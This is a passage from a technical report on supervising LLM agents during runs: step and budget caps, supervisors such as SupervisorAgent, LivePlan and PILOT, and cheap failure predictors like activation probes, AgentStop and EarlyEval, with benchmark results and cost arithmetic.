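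The three caps protect against different problems. A step limit doesn't stop a single command that hangs, so a time limit is needed too. A step limit also controls cost poorly, because cost grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, raising the limit from 40 steps to 80 roughly quadruples the tokens a run can use. Hou and colleagues recommend limiting the size of the history as well as steps and retries. A spending limit should cover the whole task, including any restarts, for the same reason that the ten-step limit in the evaluator example was not enough.

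A step cap can't distinguish slow progress from no progress. At step 40, an agent that is about to finish and one that has been stuck since step 5 have used the same number of steps. For this reason, AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* works alongside a budget and checks for repeated actions and unchanging screens.

Raising the cap therefore gains some successes but wastes more work on runs that fail. For example, if 50 of 100 runs succeed within 40 steps, 10 succeed at step 60 and 40 never succeed, raising the cap from 40 steps to 60 gains ten successes. But all 50 runs still unfinished at step 40 then continue, and each processes about another million tokens, so each additional success takes about 5 million tokens. If a supervisor could identify the ten slow successes at step 40 and stop the other runs, each would take only about 1 million. Learned failure predictors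 aim for this saving.

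## SupervisorAgent and LivePlan: correcting an agent while it works

Ending a run throws away whatever the agent has achieved. A supervisor can instead give the agent advice and let it continue. A false alarm then usually does less damage than if it had ended the run, but bad advice can still ruin a run that was going well. In two recent systems of this kind, SupervisorAgent and LivePlan, an ordinary program decides when to call a supervising model, and the model decides how to help.

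### Magentic-One's progress ledger

Microsoft built an early version of this idea into a team of agents. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a lead agent, the Orchestrator, that directs four others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator keeps a task ledger, which contains known facts, guesses and the plan. It also keeps a progress ledger, which it updates before every step by answering five questions:

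- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is the team making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

Each time the Orchestrator finds a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to a counter. When the counter passes 2, the Orchestrator writes down what may have gone wrong, revises the plan, clears the other agents' memories and starts again. If it had been directing the water-pump agent from the first section and had judged steps 3, 4 and 5 correctly, it would have made a new plan before step 6.

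Fourney and colleagues also tried a simpler Orchestrator that only chose which agent went next. Performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files or calculations. The simpler version had no plan and gave no instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the stall counter contributed.

Later systems also use the ledgers. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user has to approve each new plan. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) can use an ordinary program to maintain both ledgers because the order of the subtasks is fixed in advance.

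### How SupervisorAgent decides when to intervene

Asking a model five questions before every step is expensive. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, call their supervising model only when a simple filter flags a step. SupervisorAgent monitors a team of agents at the points where errors tend to spread: when an agent communicates with another agent, uses a tool or retrieves something from memory. After each step, the filter checks four conditions in order:

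1. A subordinate agent has delivered its final report.
2. The step produced an error.
3. The agent may be working inefficiently. On GAIA, the filter flags five identical tool calls in a row, and also sends every eighth step for a routine review.
4. The observation is longer than 3,000 characters.

The supervising model receives the overall task, the agent's subtask, the agent's recent actions and a summary of the latest step. When it assesses inefficiency, it also receives the whole team's record. Its options depend on what the filter flagged.

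| Flag | What the supervising model can do |
|---|---|
| Error | Correct the observation, add guidance, or send another agent to check a fact or investigate the error |
| Possible inefficiency | Add guidance, or approve the agent's approach |
| Long observation or final report | Replace it with a shorter version |

The option to approve matters because the filter raises many false alarms. The model is instructed to compare the effort of letting the agent finish with the effort of interrupting it and starting on a better path. An agent on page 10 of a 13-page table should normally continue, even if a search would have been quicker at the start. The first section of this report describes the same choice between continuing and restarting, but here the model estimates the effort informally. The supervisor can give guidance at most twice per subtask, so it can't keep correcting an agent that doesn't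 respond.

One GAIA question shows dogs wearing harnesses and asks which meat appears in a story that the manufacturer published on 8 December 2022. The unsupervised team paged through a blog, searched archives and social media, and gave up. In the supervised run, the supervising model told an agent to stop paging through the blog and search for the date, then let it continue at the next review. The supervisor later cut a report from 47,902 characters to 1,438, and the team correctly answered "bacon". But the unsupervised team had been searching a different manufacturer's website, so better guidance about paging would not have been enough for it to find the answer.

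### What SupervisorAgent saved

Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to a team built with Smolagent, a library for building agents, and tested it on 165 GAIA questions. The team answered 50.9% correctly with or without the supervisor. Average token use per question fell 29.7%, from about 528,000 to 371,000. The lower figure includes the 57,000 tokens the supervisor used. Without them, the reduction would be 40.5%.

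They then removed one intervention at a time.

| Version | Correct answers | Tokens saved | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 50.9% | – | 234 seconds |
| Full SupervisorAgent | 50.9% | 29.7% | 321 seconds |
| Without error correction | 47.9% | 32.9% | 281 seconds |
| Without guidance on inefficiency | 48.5% | 31.1% | 272 seconds |
| Without shortening | 49.7% | 16.0% | 236 seconds |

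Shortening long texts accounted for about half of the saving and almost all of the delay. The saving was slightly larger when the supervisor still shortened texts but gave no guidance about loops and detours.

Lin and colleagues conclude that error correction and guidance are necessary for accuracy. The evidence is weak, since agents got only five fewer answers right out of 165 without error correction and four fewer without guidance, and each score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The researchers also warn that shortening what agents read can go too far, because agents use apparent clutter, such as the structure of a web page or a note that text has been cut off, to decide what to do next.

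Results on five other benchmarks, with the smaller model Qwen3-32B in every role, were mixed.

| Benchmark | Score without supervisor | Score with supervisor | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-hard (arithmetic) | 74.3 | 75.5 | 9.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30.0 | 36.7 | 18.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 92.1 | 92.7 | 23.7% |
| MBPP (basic programming) | 85.7 | 84.4 | 6.6% |
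| DROP (reading comprehension) | 81.1 | 79.8 | 5.6% |

The largest gain, on AIME, amounts to two more problems out of 30.

These savings also depend on how wasteful the original team was. On MBPP, a single call to Qwen3-32B scored 80.1 using about 270 tokens, while the unsupervised team used 111,000 tokens to score 85.7. When Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to AWorld, a less wasteful framework, AWorld answered 11 of 30 hard questions correctly instead of 7, but its token use rose from 155,000 to 224,000 per question. They report a 37% saving because they compare this with AWorld's own checking agent, which raised token use to 354,000.

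### How LivePlan detects drift

LivePlan focuses on the agent's behaviour and leaves its observations unchanged. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, 2026) built it for SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. SWE-agent is supposed to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a repair (a "patch") and check that it works, in that order.

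One of LivePlan's two representations of the trajectory is a graph in which each distinct thought or action is a point and arrows show their order. When the agent repeats an earlier thought or action, an arrow leads back to the existing point. This makes a cycle of three steps, which OpenHands' rules miss, as visible as a single repeated step.

The other is a sequence of phases. If N stands for navigating the code, R for reproducing the bug, P for patching and V for validating the patch, a sound run might be NNNRPPV. A run that goes NNNP and then tries to submit has skipped validation. A run that goes NNNNNNNN has spent eight steps navigating, over the limit of seven steps in one phase.

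LivePlan checks ten rules, which fall into four groups.

| Drift | What the rules detect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Plan violation | Patching before finding the relevant code, or submitting without a patch or without validating it | Block the action and advise |
| Oscillation | The same thoughts or actions recurring without progress | Block the action and advise |
| Long stagnation | More than seven steps in a row in one phase | Allow the action and advise |
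| Repeated action | Returning to an earlier action | Allow the action and advise |

LivePlan checks each step after the agent proposes it and before the program carries it out. If no rule matches, the step goes ahead without a call to a supervising model. If a rule matches, LivePlan calls an advisor model, or sends a stock message if fewer than five steps have passed since the last call. The advisor receives the bug report, the recent steps, any previous advice and the stock message, and recommends only what to do next. LivePlan can block at most five actions in a row before it lets the agent proceed.

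In one unsupervised run, the agent wrote an incomplete patch, got stuck on its own test scripts and failed after 55 steps. In the supervised run, LivePlan detected at step 22 that the agent had spent too long on validation. The advisor instructed it to leave the tests and inspect the main logic, and the agent submitted a working patch at step 33.

### LivePlan's results

Liu and colleagues tested three agents on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repair tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex advised the first two agents in the table, and MiniMax-M3 advised the third.

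| Model running the agent | Pro: alone | Pro: with LivePlan | Verified: alone | Verified: with LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 34.1% | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 28.4% | 37.8% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 58.0% | 74.2% | 79.2% |

The average gain was about 10 percentage points, at an extra cost of 8 cents per task. For MiniMax-M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, however, LivePlan lowered the cost from 30 cents to 25.

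Chance explains part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues ran the unsupervised agents twice on SWE-bench Pro, 12% to 20% of the tasks had different results. Excluding those tasks, LivePlan gained 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points. The researchers call this comparable to the full result, but it is only about 60% as large. The gain should shrink somewhat, since advice is most likely to help on tasks that the agent sometimes solves. However, if the agents solved each excluded task in exactly one of the two runs, their unsupervised averages were about 25%, 17% and 53%. LivePlan's gains over those averages are about 9, 11 and 5 points, smaller than reported but still substantial.

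The advisors were also stronger than the agents, so some of the improvement may come from a better model solving the difficult part. Liu and colleagues don't report how many tasks the advisors would have solved alone. Without an advisor, the rules and stock messages raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 1.7 to 5.8 points. On the tasks with consistent results, they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 3.8 points and the other two agents' scores by almost nothing.

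### Does an LLM judge add instability?

Liu and colleagues object to using an LLM judge to decide whether a run is in trouble. Such judges make mistakes, and their verdicts can vary, which adds randomness to an already unpredictable agent. A model asked to diagnose a run and give advice may also invent a problem, because the request implies that there is one.

In a test without LivePlan's rules, the same advisor reviewed the agent's run every five steps. In one run, the agent had just opened the code containing the bug when the advisor wrongly concluded that the agent still had to find the bug. The agent spent five more steps exploring. By the time the advisor suggested a patch, the agent had decided to submit its unfinished work.

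They also tested SAGE, a method in which a model reads a finished run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. The table shows the combined results for all three agents on SWE-bench Pro. A rescued run is one that succeeded after the agent had failed alone, and a broken run is the reverse.

| Method | Runs rescued | Runs broken |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 63 | 60 |
| LivePlan's rules with stock messages only | 68 | 44 |
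| Advisor every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |

The periodic advisor turned slightly more failures into successes than LivePlan did, but it also turned four times as many successes into failures. Some results would have changed without any advice, but that is true of all four methods, so the comparison supports using rules to decide when to consult a model.

It doesn't show that unstable judgment caused the damage. The version with stock messages used the same fixed rules as LivePlan and still broke 44 runs, so a consistent trigger was not enough to protect good runs, and the quality of the advice also mattered.

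SupervisorAgent provides only indirect evidence on the objection. Like LivePlan, it filters steps with fixed rules, so a model doesn't have to read every one. Once called, SupervisorAgent's model judges whether the agent is really being inefficient and can approve its approach. LivePlan's advisor is instead given a message describing a problem and has to recommend something, which seems to invite the bias that Liu and colleagues warn about. Lin and colleagues found that their supervisor kept accuracy the same and reduced the variance in token use by 63% on GAIA's middle level of difficulty. So an LLM judge doesn't necessarily make token use less predictable, but this variance includes differences between questions. Running the judge repeatedly on the same trajectory would test the objection directly.

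LivePlan's fixed rules about phases require a task with a known order of work, which a GAIA question usually lacks. The rules also flag most runs, including successful ones. The longest phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful unsupervised runs and 7.6 in failed ones, so a limit of seven steps can't separate them cleanly. LivePlan called its advisor in 83% of MiniMax-M2.5's runs on SWE-bench Pro, and 58% of all runs succeeded, so at least 41% both triggered advice and succeeded. A supervisor that stopped every run these rules flagged would therefore lose most of the successes.

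### PILOT: steering or aborting a worker

A supervisor can also combine advice with the power to stop a run. In *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor assigns work to one or more worker agents, with the same model serving as both supervisor and worker. A worker can report progress or pause to ask a question, and the program alerts the supervisor to errors and inactivity. The supervisor can send guidance for the worker's next turn, or abort the worker and start another.

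On Terminal-Bench 2.0, PILOT completed 71.9% of tasks with GLM-5.1 and 71.3% with Kimi-K2.6. Pi, the single-agent system PILOT is built on, completed 65.7% and 66.9% respectively with the same models.

One task was to write a program for CoreWars, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory. The worker spent over twenty minutes adjusting a program that kept tying its matches. The supervisor told it to find a published program and test that against the actual opponents. The worker did so, and its adapted version won often enough to pass.

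Such rescues were rare. Xiao and colleagues read the successful runs and credited steering with helping in 2.3% of them for GLM-5.1 and 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6. For GLM-5.1, those runs account for less than 2 of the 6 points gained over Pi. The rest may come from giving each worker a fresh record, or from chance. For Kimi-K2.6, the runs that steering helped make up about 7.6% of all attempts, which is more than the gain of 4.4 points. Some of them would probably have succeeded anyway, or steering may have spoiled other runs, which Xiao and colleagues did not count.

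### How a correction can ruin a good run

The clearest danger is false information. In one task that SWE-agent had solved alone, SAGE's new plan directed it to a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without a patch.

Correct advice can also do harm. On another task, MiniMax-M2.5 working alone read code until step 24, then wrote a successful patch. With LivePlan, the rule about long navigation triggered an intervention at step 14. The advisor correctly identified all five parts of the repair, and the agent began editing, but it later wrongly decided that one part was a mistake, undid it and submitted an incomplete patch. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent not following the advice. But the intervention may also have come too early, since the agent working alone had started to patch ten steps later.

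Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found much greater harm. They trained a small model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning that the run was likely to fail.

Predicting failure accurately didn't make the intervention useful. With MiniMax-M2.1 as the agent, success on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, fell from 64.0% to 38.5% under the best of four versions of the intervention. On GAIA it fell from 46.7% to 16.7%. Two other agents lost between 0 and 4.4 points under the best version for each.

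Vasudev and colleagues explain the results by weighing rescued runs against broken ones. Let *f* be the agent's failure rate without help, *r* the share of failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it breaks. The success rate then changes by

f × r − (1 − f) × d

which is positive only when f > d/(r + d).

In a trial on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. Intervention turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of the time, so it helped here only because the agent rarely succeeded without it. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised this agent's success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

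The same calculation shows why LivePlan's low number of broken runs matters. On SWE-bench Pro, MiniMax-M2.5 alone solved about 140 tasks and failed about 126. The periodic advisor rescued 22 of the failures and broke 17 of the successes, while LivePlan rescued 21 and broke 7. If these rates stayed the same for other agents, the periodic advisor would help those that fail more than about 41% of the time, and LivePlan those that fail more than about 23% of the time. For an agent that fails 30% of the time, the periodic advisor would lower the success rate by about 3 points and LivePlan would raise it by about 1.5.

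More informative advice may not cause the large losses that Vasudev and colleagues found. Their warnings included no diagnosis or suggested next step, so an agent might well abandon a sound approach without having a better one.

They recommend running 50 tasks with and without the supervisor before deploying it, to estimate *f*, *r* and *d*. This is a small sample for an agent that rarely succeeds. At ALFWorld's success rate of about 11%, 50 tasks produce only five or six successes, so a developer would need to run the tasks several times to learn how often the supervisor causes the agent to fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

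## Stopping doomed runs with cheap failure predictors

A supervisor that expects a run to fail can end it instead of advising the agent. This saves money only if its predictions are accurate and cost less than the steps they avoid. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predict failure from the agent's internal activations, using a simple formula that takes almost no compute. It can sometimes predict failure after a single action.

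### A linear probe on the agent's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. This list is the model's hidden state, and it contains information about the text so far and about what the model is likely to do next. For instance, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) used a coding agent's hidden state to predict properties of programs that the agent wrote later in the run.

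A linear probe turns the hidden state into a prediction. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant. Suppose there were only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3 and a constant of −0.5. The sum would be 0.3 and the probability of failure 57%.

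To find the probe's weights, Ruan and colleagues recorded 800 complete runs for each combination of agent and environment, each labelled as a success or failure. From each round (one action and its result), they took the hidden state of one layer at the last token of the action. Training minimises the same loss as for an outcome-trained reward model, plus a penalty on large weights that discourages the probe from memorising the training runs. They trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds, using the runs still going at that point, and left the agent's own model unchanged.

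The agents were three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, tested in the simulated shop WebShop and in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from multi-step recipes. After the first round of TextCraft, the probes had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. Early prediction was harder in WebShop. The probe for Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.59 after the first round and reached 0.90 by the third, while the probe for Llama-3.2-3B stayed near chance for the first two rounds.

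Ruan and colleagues trained a predictor only on outward signs, such as token probabilities, record length and the number of error messages. It was barely better than chance after the first round and became useful around the third or fourth, when over a third of the runs had already ended. A probe may outperform this predictor partly because it recognises hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that early probes on two coding agents averaged only about 0.51 at separating successes from failures on the same task.

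### Why repeated checks lose good runs

As with the entropy test for loops, each additional check is another chance to stop a good run. If the checks' errors are independent, five checks that each keep 98% of good runs will together keep 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Ten checks that each keep 95% will together keep 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the supervisor stops about 40% of the runs that would have succeeded, even though each check looks accurate. To keep 90% of good runs over 50 checks, each check would have to keep 99.8%.

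In practice the errors overlap to some extent. If all ten checks stop the same 5% of good runs, perhaps because those runs start in an unusual way, 95% survive, but if each check stops a different 5%, only half do. A developer therefore can't calculate the overall loss from the separate error rates and has to measure it on complete runs. A late check also loses a smaller share of all good runs than its error rate, because some have already finished. If half of the good runs finish before a check and it stops 2% of the rest, it loses 1% of all successes.

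One solution is to count each run once, however many checks it goes through. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest failure score each successful run received at any check, then sets a single threshold that at most 5% of these scores reach. With 20 successful runs, for example, the threshold can stop at most one of them.

A threshold set this way is guaranteed to keep the target share of successful runs only among the runs used for calibration. Liang and colleagues set a threshold with 90 successful runs from one collection of coding tasks, then applied it to GPT-5.6 Luna on two other collections. The supervisor kept 99.0% of the successes on SWE-bench Verified but only 72.2% on part of SWE-bench Pro, where the target was 95%.

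### How the cascade divides its losses

Ruan and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of the first six rounds. They call each check a gate and the sequence a cascade. The developer chooses the share of good runs that must survive the whole cascade, such as 90%, which allows a false alarm rate of 10%. The program then divides the permitted false alarms among the gates. Stopping a doomed run at an earlier gate avoids more wasted work, but there is better evidence at later gates.

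It does this in four steps:

1. It divides the tasks into three groups: 20% for setting thresholds, 20% for comparing cascades and 60% for the final test. All attempts at a task go into the same group.
2. For each gate, it considers six settings, which require the gate to keep at least 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100% of the good runs that reach it. It finds the strictest threshold that satisfies each setting with 95% confidence. The 100% setting switches the gate off.
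3. It tries all 46,656 combinations of settings on the second group of tasks, and rejects those that keep less than the overall target plus a safety margin of two percentage points.
4. It picks the remaining combination that saves the most compute. If none remains, the supervisor never stops a run.

The confidence requirement makes the gates stop fewer runs. Suppose 60 good runs are available to calibrate a gate at the 95% setting. A gate that really kept only 95% of good runs would let all 60 through about 5% of the time, so the gate meets the requirement only if it stops none of them. It can then stop only runs with a higher failure score than any of the 60.

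The 98% setting needs at least 149 successful runs. The first group contains only about 160 runs in total, so the 98% and 99% settings also switch the gate off unless nearly all of those runs succeed. This may be why using the same setting for all six gates worked badly, saving at most 8.3% of compute with a 90% target and nothing with a 95% target.

### Compute saved

The table shows the share of generated tokens that the supervisor saved, averaged over 20 random splits of the tasks. The single gate is the best one the program found at any round.

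| Environment and agent | Single gate, 90% target | Cascade, 90% target | Single gate, 95% target | Cascade, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 25.8% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 10.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 8.0% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 1.1% | 13.6% |
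| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 3.8% | 41.5% |

With the 90% target, the cascade saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much as the single gate. The 8.8 figure comes from Llama in WebShop, where the single gate saved almost nothing. The cascade's advantage ranged from 13 to 47 percentage points.

Some of the advantage may come from the cautious calibration. When Ruan and colleagues set a single gate at the first round to keep 95% of good runs, it kept about 97%, so it stopped only about 3% of good runs when it could have stopped 5%. Several cautious gates can together get closer to that 5% limit.

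The cascades in the table use both activations and outward signs, but the savings came from the activations. With a 95% target in WebShop, a cascade for Qwen3-1.7B saved 41.6% using activations alone and 9.9% using outward signs alone. Adding the outward signs to the activations didn't help. Ruan and colleagues kept the outward signs simple on purpose, so a better predictor based on outward signs might narrow the gap.

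Averaged over 20 cascades, the share of good runs kept was always within 2.4 points of the target, but a developer would use only one cascade. In a separate test on TextCraft, 1 to 4 of the 20 cascades missed their target, depending on the target. Without the safety margin, 6 to 12 missed.

When successes are scarce, the method rarely stops runs. In ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs, which left few successes for calibration. With a 95% target, the cascade saved 2.4% of compute.

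### Choosing a target

As with the stopping rule, the best target depends on what a success is worth. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at $1 each and half would succeed. If the cascade saves as much as it did for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the 95% target would save $45 and lose 2.5 successes, while the 90% target would save about $60 and lose 5.

The 90% target saves an average of 12 dollars for each success lost. But moving from 95% to 90% saves only 15 dollars more and loses another 2.5 successes, or 6 dollars saved per additional success lost. If a success is worth 10 dollars, the developer's net gain is 20 dollars with the 95% target and only 10 with the 90% target. With the savings for Llama in WebShop, the developer would lose about 25 dollars with the 90% target, because it saves 25 dollars and gives up successes worth 50.

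### How many labelled runs a guarantee requires

The safety margin makes it likely that a cascade meets its target but doesn't guarantee it. To get a guarantee, the developer has to finalise the cascade and then test it on runs that weren't used to choose it. The savings in the table come from cascades without this guarantee.

If a cascade really kept only a share ρ of good runs, *n* good runs would all survive with probability ρⁿ. To certify ρ with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, so

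n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ.

That is 29 successful runs for a target of 90%, 59 for 95%, 149 for 98% and 299 for 99%. Only successes count, so an agent that often fails needs many more runs. At Qwen3-1.7B's success rate on ALFWorld, 299 successes would take about 1,350 runs.

These figures are minimums for a cascade that stops none of the good runs in the sample. A cascade that stops some of them needs a larger sample. If it keeps 92% of the good runs, certifying that it keeps at least 90% takes more than 600 successful runs. The guarantee applies only to runs like those in the sample. Ruan and colleagues advise developers to retrain the probe and reset the thresholds when the tasks change.

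Training and calibrating on 800 runs costs at least as much as the runs themselves, unless the developer already has the records. A cascade that cuts the average cost of a run by 60% recovers that money after about 1,330 further runs, and one that cuts it by 25% does so after 3,200. Monitoring costs and a separate certification sample would raise the number of runs needed to break even.

### AgentStop: predicting failure from the model's confidence

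Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, wanted to save energy when agents run on personal computers. On their laptop, a failed attempt at a coding task used about 3 watt-hours, or 3% of a large laptop battery. Their predictor uses three kinds of information about each step so far:

- the ten lowest probabilities that the model assigned to tokens it generated
- the number of tokens it generated
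- how much of the text repeats the step before

Low probabilities suggest that the model was uncertain, a long answer suggests that it was having difficulty, and repetition suggests that it may be in a loop. A set of decision trees combines this information. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the lowest probability is below some value, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees use negligible energy.

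AgentStop checks a run only once, after a step chosen in advance, so errors can't accumulate over repeated checks. Its AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.7. The table shows its results with two 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, one for questions and one for code. In each case, it lost less than 5% of the successes.

| Task | Success rate without AgentStop | When it checks | Reduction in wasted energy |
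|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (simple factual questions) | 86% | After step 3 or 4 | 25% |
| FRAMES (questions that need several documents) | 62% | After step 5 | 22% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19% | After step 5 | 18–19% |

Wasted energy means the energy used by failed runs, including runs that would have succeeded if AgentStop hadn't stopped them. AgentStop therefore saves a smaller share of total energy than of wasted energy, especially on SimpleQA, where most runs succeed. Stopping too many runs can increase the waste, because the energy already used by a run that would have succeeded then counts as wasted.

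Pham and colleagues achieved most of this on FRAMES with a simpler measure, telling the agent to keep its reasoning concise. Wasted energy fell by 17.5%. Accuracy was 60%, against 61% with AgentStop, a negligible difference on 668 questions. In the coding test, no run succeeded after step 60, so they cut off all runs there before measuring AgentStop's savings. A developer could get the additional saving from that cutoff with an ordinary step limit.

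AgentStop was no better than random guessing for Qwen3-1.7B, and a predictor trained on the larger model did not work on the smaller one. Ruan and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for the same model in TextCraft. A small model's activations may therefore predict failures that its token probabilities do not, but the two methods were tested on different tasks. AgentStop did transfer between the two sets of questions, with an AUROC of about 0.65 in both directions.

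### EarlyEval: shortening benchmark runs

Benchmarks are also expensive to run. One pass over the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs between 715 and 935 dollars with three recent models, and a team may repeat it after every change to its agent. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces this cost by stopping a run once its result seems clear and recording the predicted result. Unlike a supervisor that only stops doomed runs, it also stops runs predicted to succeed. In one 45-step run, for example, a coding agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing it.

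EarlyEval uses two sets of decision trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure. They learn from other agents' runs on the same benchmark and use three groups of features:

- **Behaviour:** how often the agent has edited, searched, run tests or repeated itself, when it first did each, and which errors it has met
- **Text:** numerical summaries of the task, the actions and the responses
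- **Reference solution:** how closely the agent's work matches the correct answer, if the benchmark publishes one

After every step, each set of trees gives a probability, and the program stops the run when either one passes a threshold.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Average error in an agent's score | Steps saved by predicting failure only | Correct predictions of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
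| SWE-bench Verified | 95% | 26.0% | 1.1 points | 15.4% | 96.7% |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar model | 90% | 25.4% | 2.1 points | 24.6% | 89.4% |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar agent software | 85% | 17.7% | 2.0 points | 12.7% | 91.8% |
| Toolathlon (tasks with many tools) | 90% | 23.0% | 0.9 points | 23.0% | 96.6% |

Shi and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing how large the errors were, so a team that has to choose one in advance may do slightly worse. Removing the reference solution lowered the saving on SWE-bench Verified only from 26.0% to 24.7%, while removing the behavioural features lowered it to 16.4%.

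The last column is not the false alarm rate. On Terminal-Bench with an unfamiliar model, EarlyEval stopped 19.3% of runs as failures, and 10.6% of those, or about 2% of all runs, would have succeeded. For an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, that would be 5% of its successes, similar to AgentStop's limit.

EarlyEval ranked agents almost as the full benchmarks did. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 16 agents kept the same rank. However, predicting only failures can lower an agent's score but never raise it, and the best agents have the most successes that could be mistaken for failures. On Terminal-Bench with unfamiliar models, this method underrated OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5, one of the top three agents, by 4.6 points, compared with an average of 2.0. A team could therefore underestimate how much a new version of its agent has improved. An average error of a point or two is also too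 large for judging small changes. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for frequent checks during development and full runs for published scores.

Supervising a user's agent is harder than shortening a benchmark. EarlyEval learns from many earlier attempts at the same tasks, which don't exist for a user's new task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that after one step, EarlyEval's features scored only 0.49 to 0.52 at separating good and bad attempts at the same task.

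### Who can use each predictor

A probe needs the model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can use it, such as the company that provides the model or a developer running an open model on their own computers. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet receives only its output.

Getting activations from open models also takes some engineering. Ruan and colleagues obtained them by replaying recorded runs through the model. For live use, they point to vLLM, a program for running open models, which can output activations while the agent works. Its documented method writes them to shared storage and requires the developer to turn off one of vLLM's methods for processing long prompts. Ruan and colleagues did not measure how this affects speed or cost, so a 60% cut in tokens may not reduce cost by the same proportion.

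AgentStop, like the entropy test, needs token probabilities. Pham and colleagues had to run their agents with llama.cpp because Ollama, another popular program for local models, did not provide these probabilities.

EarlyEval and StopLoss need only the text of the run, so they also work with closed models. *PrefixGuard* (2026) predicts failure from the record of the run so far, and *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) does the same for web agents.

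The choice also affects how often the developer must retrain the predictor. A probe's weights apply to one layer of one model, so a new model needs a new probe, and AgentStop's failure to transfer suggests it has the same limitation. EarlyEval can evaluate models that weren't in its training data, but it did worse with unfamiliar agent software, which changes the order and pace of an agent's steps. A developer who often switches models but keeps the same software would therefore probably do better with a text-based predictor.

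## Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart: abandoning a coding run and trying again

Stopping a failing run saves money, but the user still has no result. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor that ends a coding agent's run when it predicts failure, then starts a new run that can reuse the old one's edits. With one model, this raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8% but used 44% more tokens. Stopping without restarting saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models, at a false alarm rate of about 5%. Later papers question whether such a supervisor can detect that a run is going wrong, or only that the task is hard.

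### The monitor

Fail-Fast, the part that predicts failure, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the models running the agents. It reads the task description, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code. Like EarlyEval, it needs only the text of the run.

A linear formula, called a head, turns the monitor's hidden state into a prediction, much as a probe does with the agent's hidden state. One head predicts whether the run will succeed, and another predicts how much of the repair the agent has done.

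Wang and colleagues labeled progress for training using the tests that come with each SWE-bench task. Some of these tests fail because of the bug and should pass after a correct repair. They replayed each run's commands in a fresh copy of the software and tested the code as it changed. If the code passed one of four such tests, the label was 0.25 until another edit changed the result. The progress label shows where in a run the code improved, whereas the final outcome gives only one label for up to 100 steps. In one comparison, adding the progress label raised the catch rate from 35.5% to 41.7% at a 5% false alarm rate, but made almost no difference at 10%.

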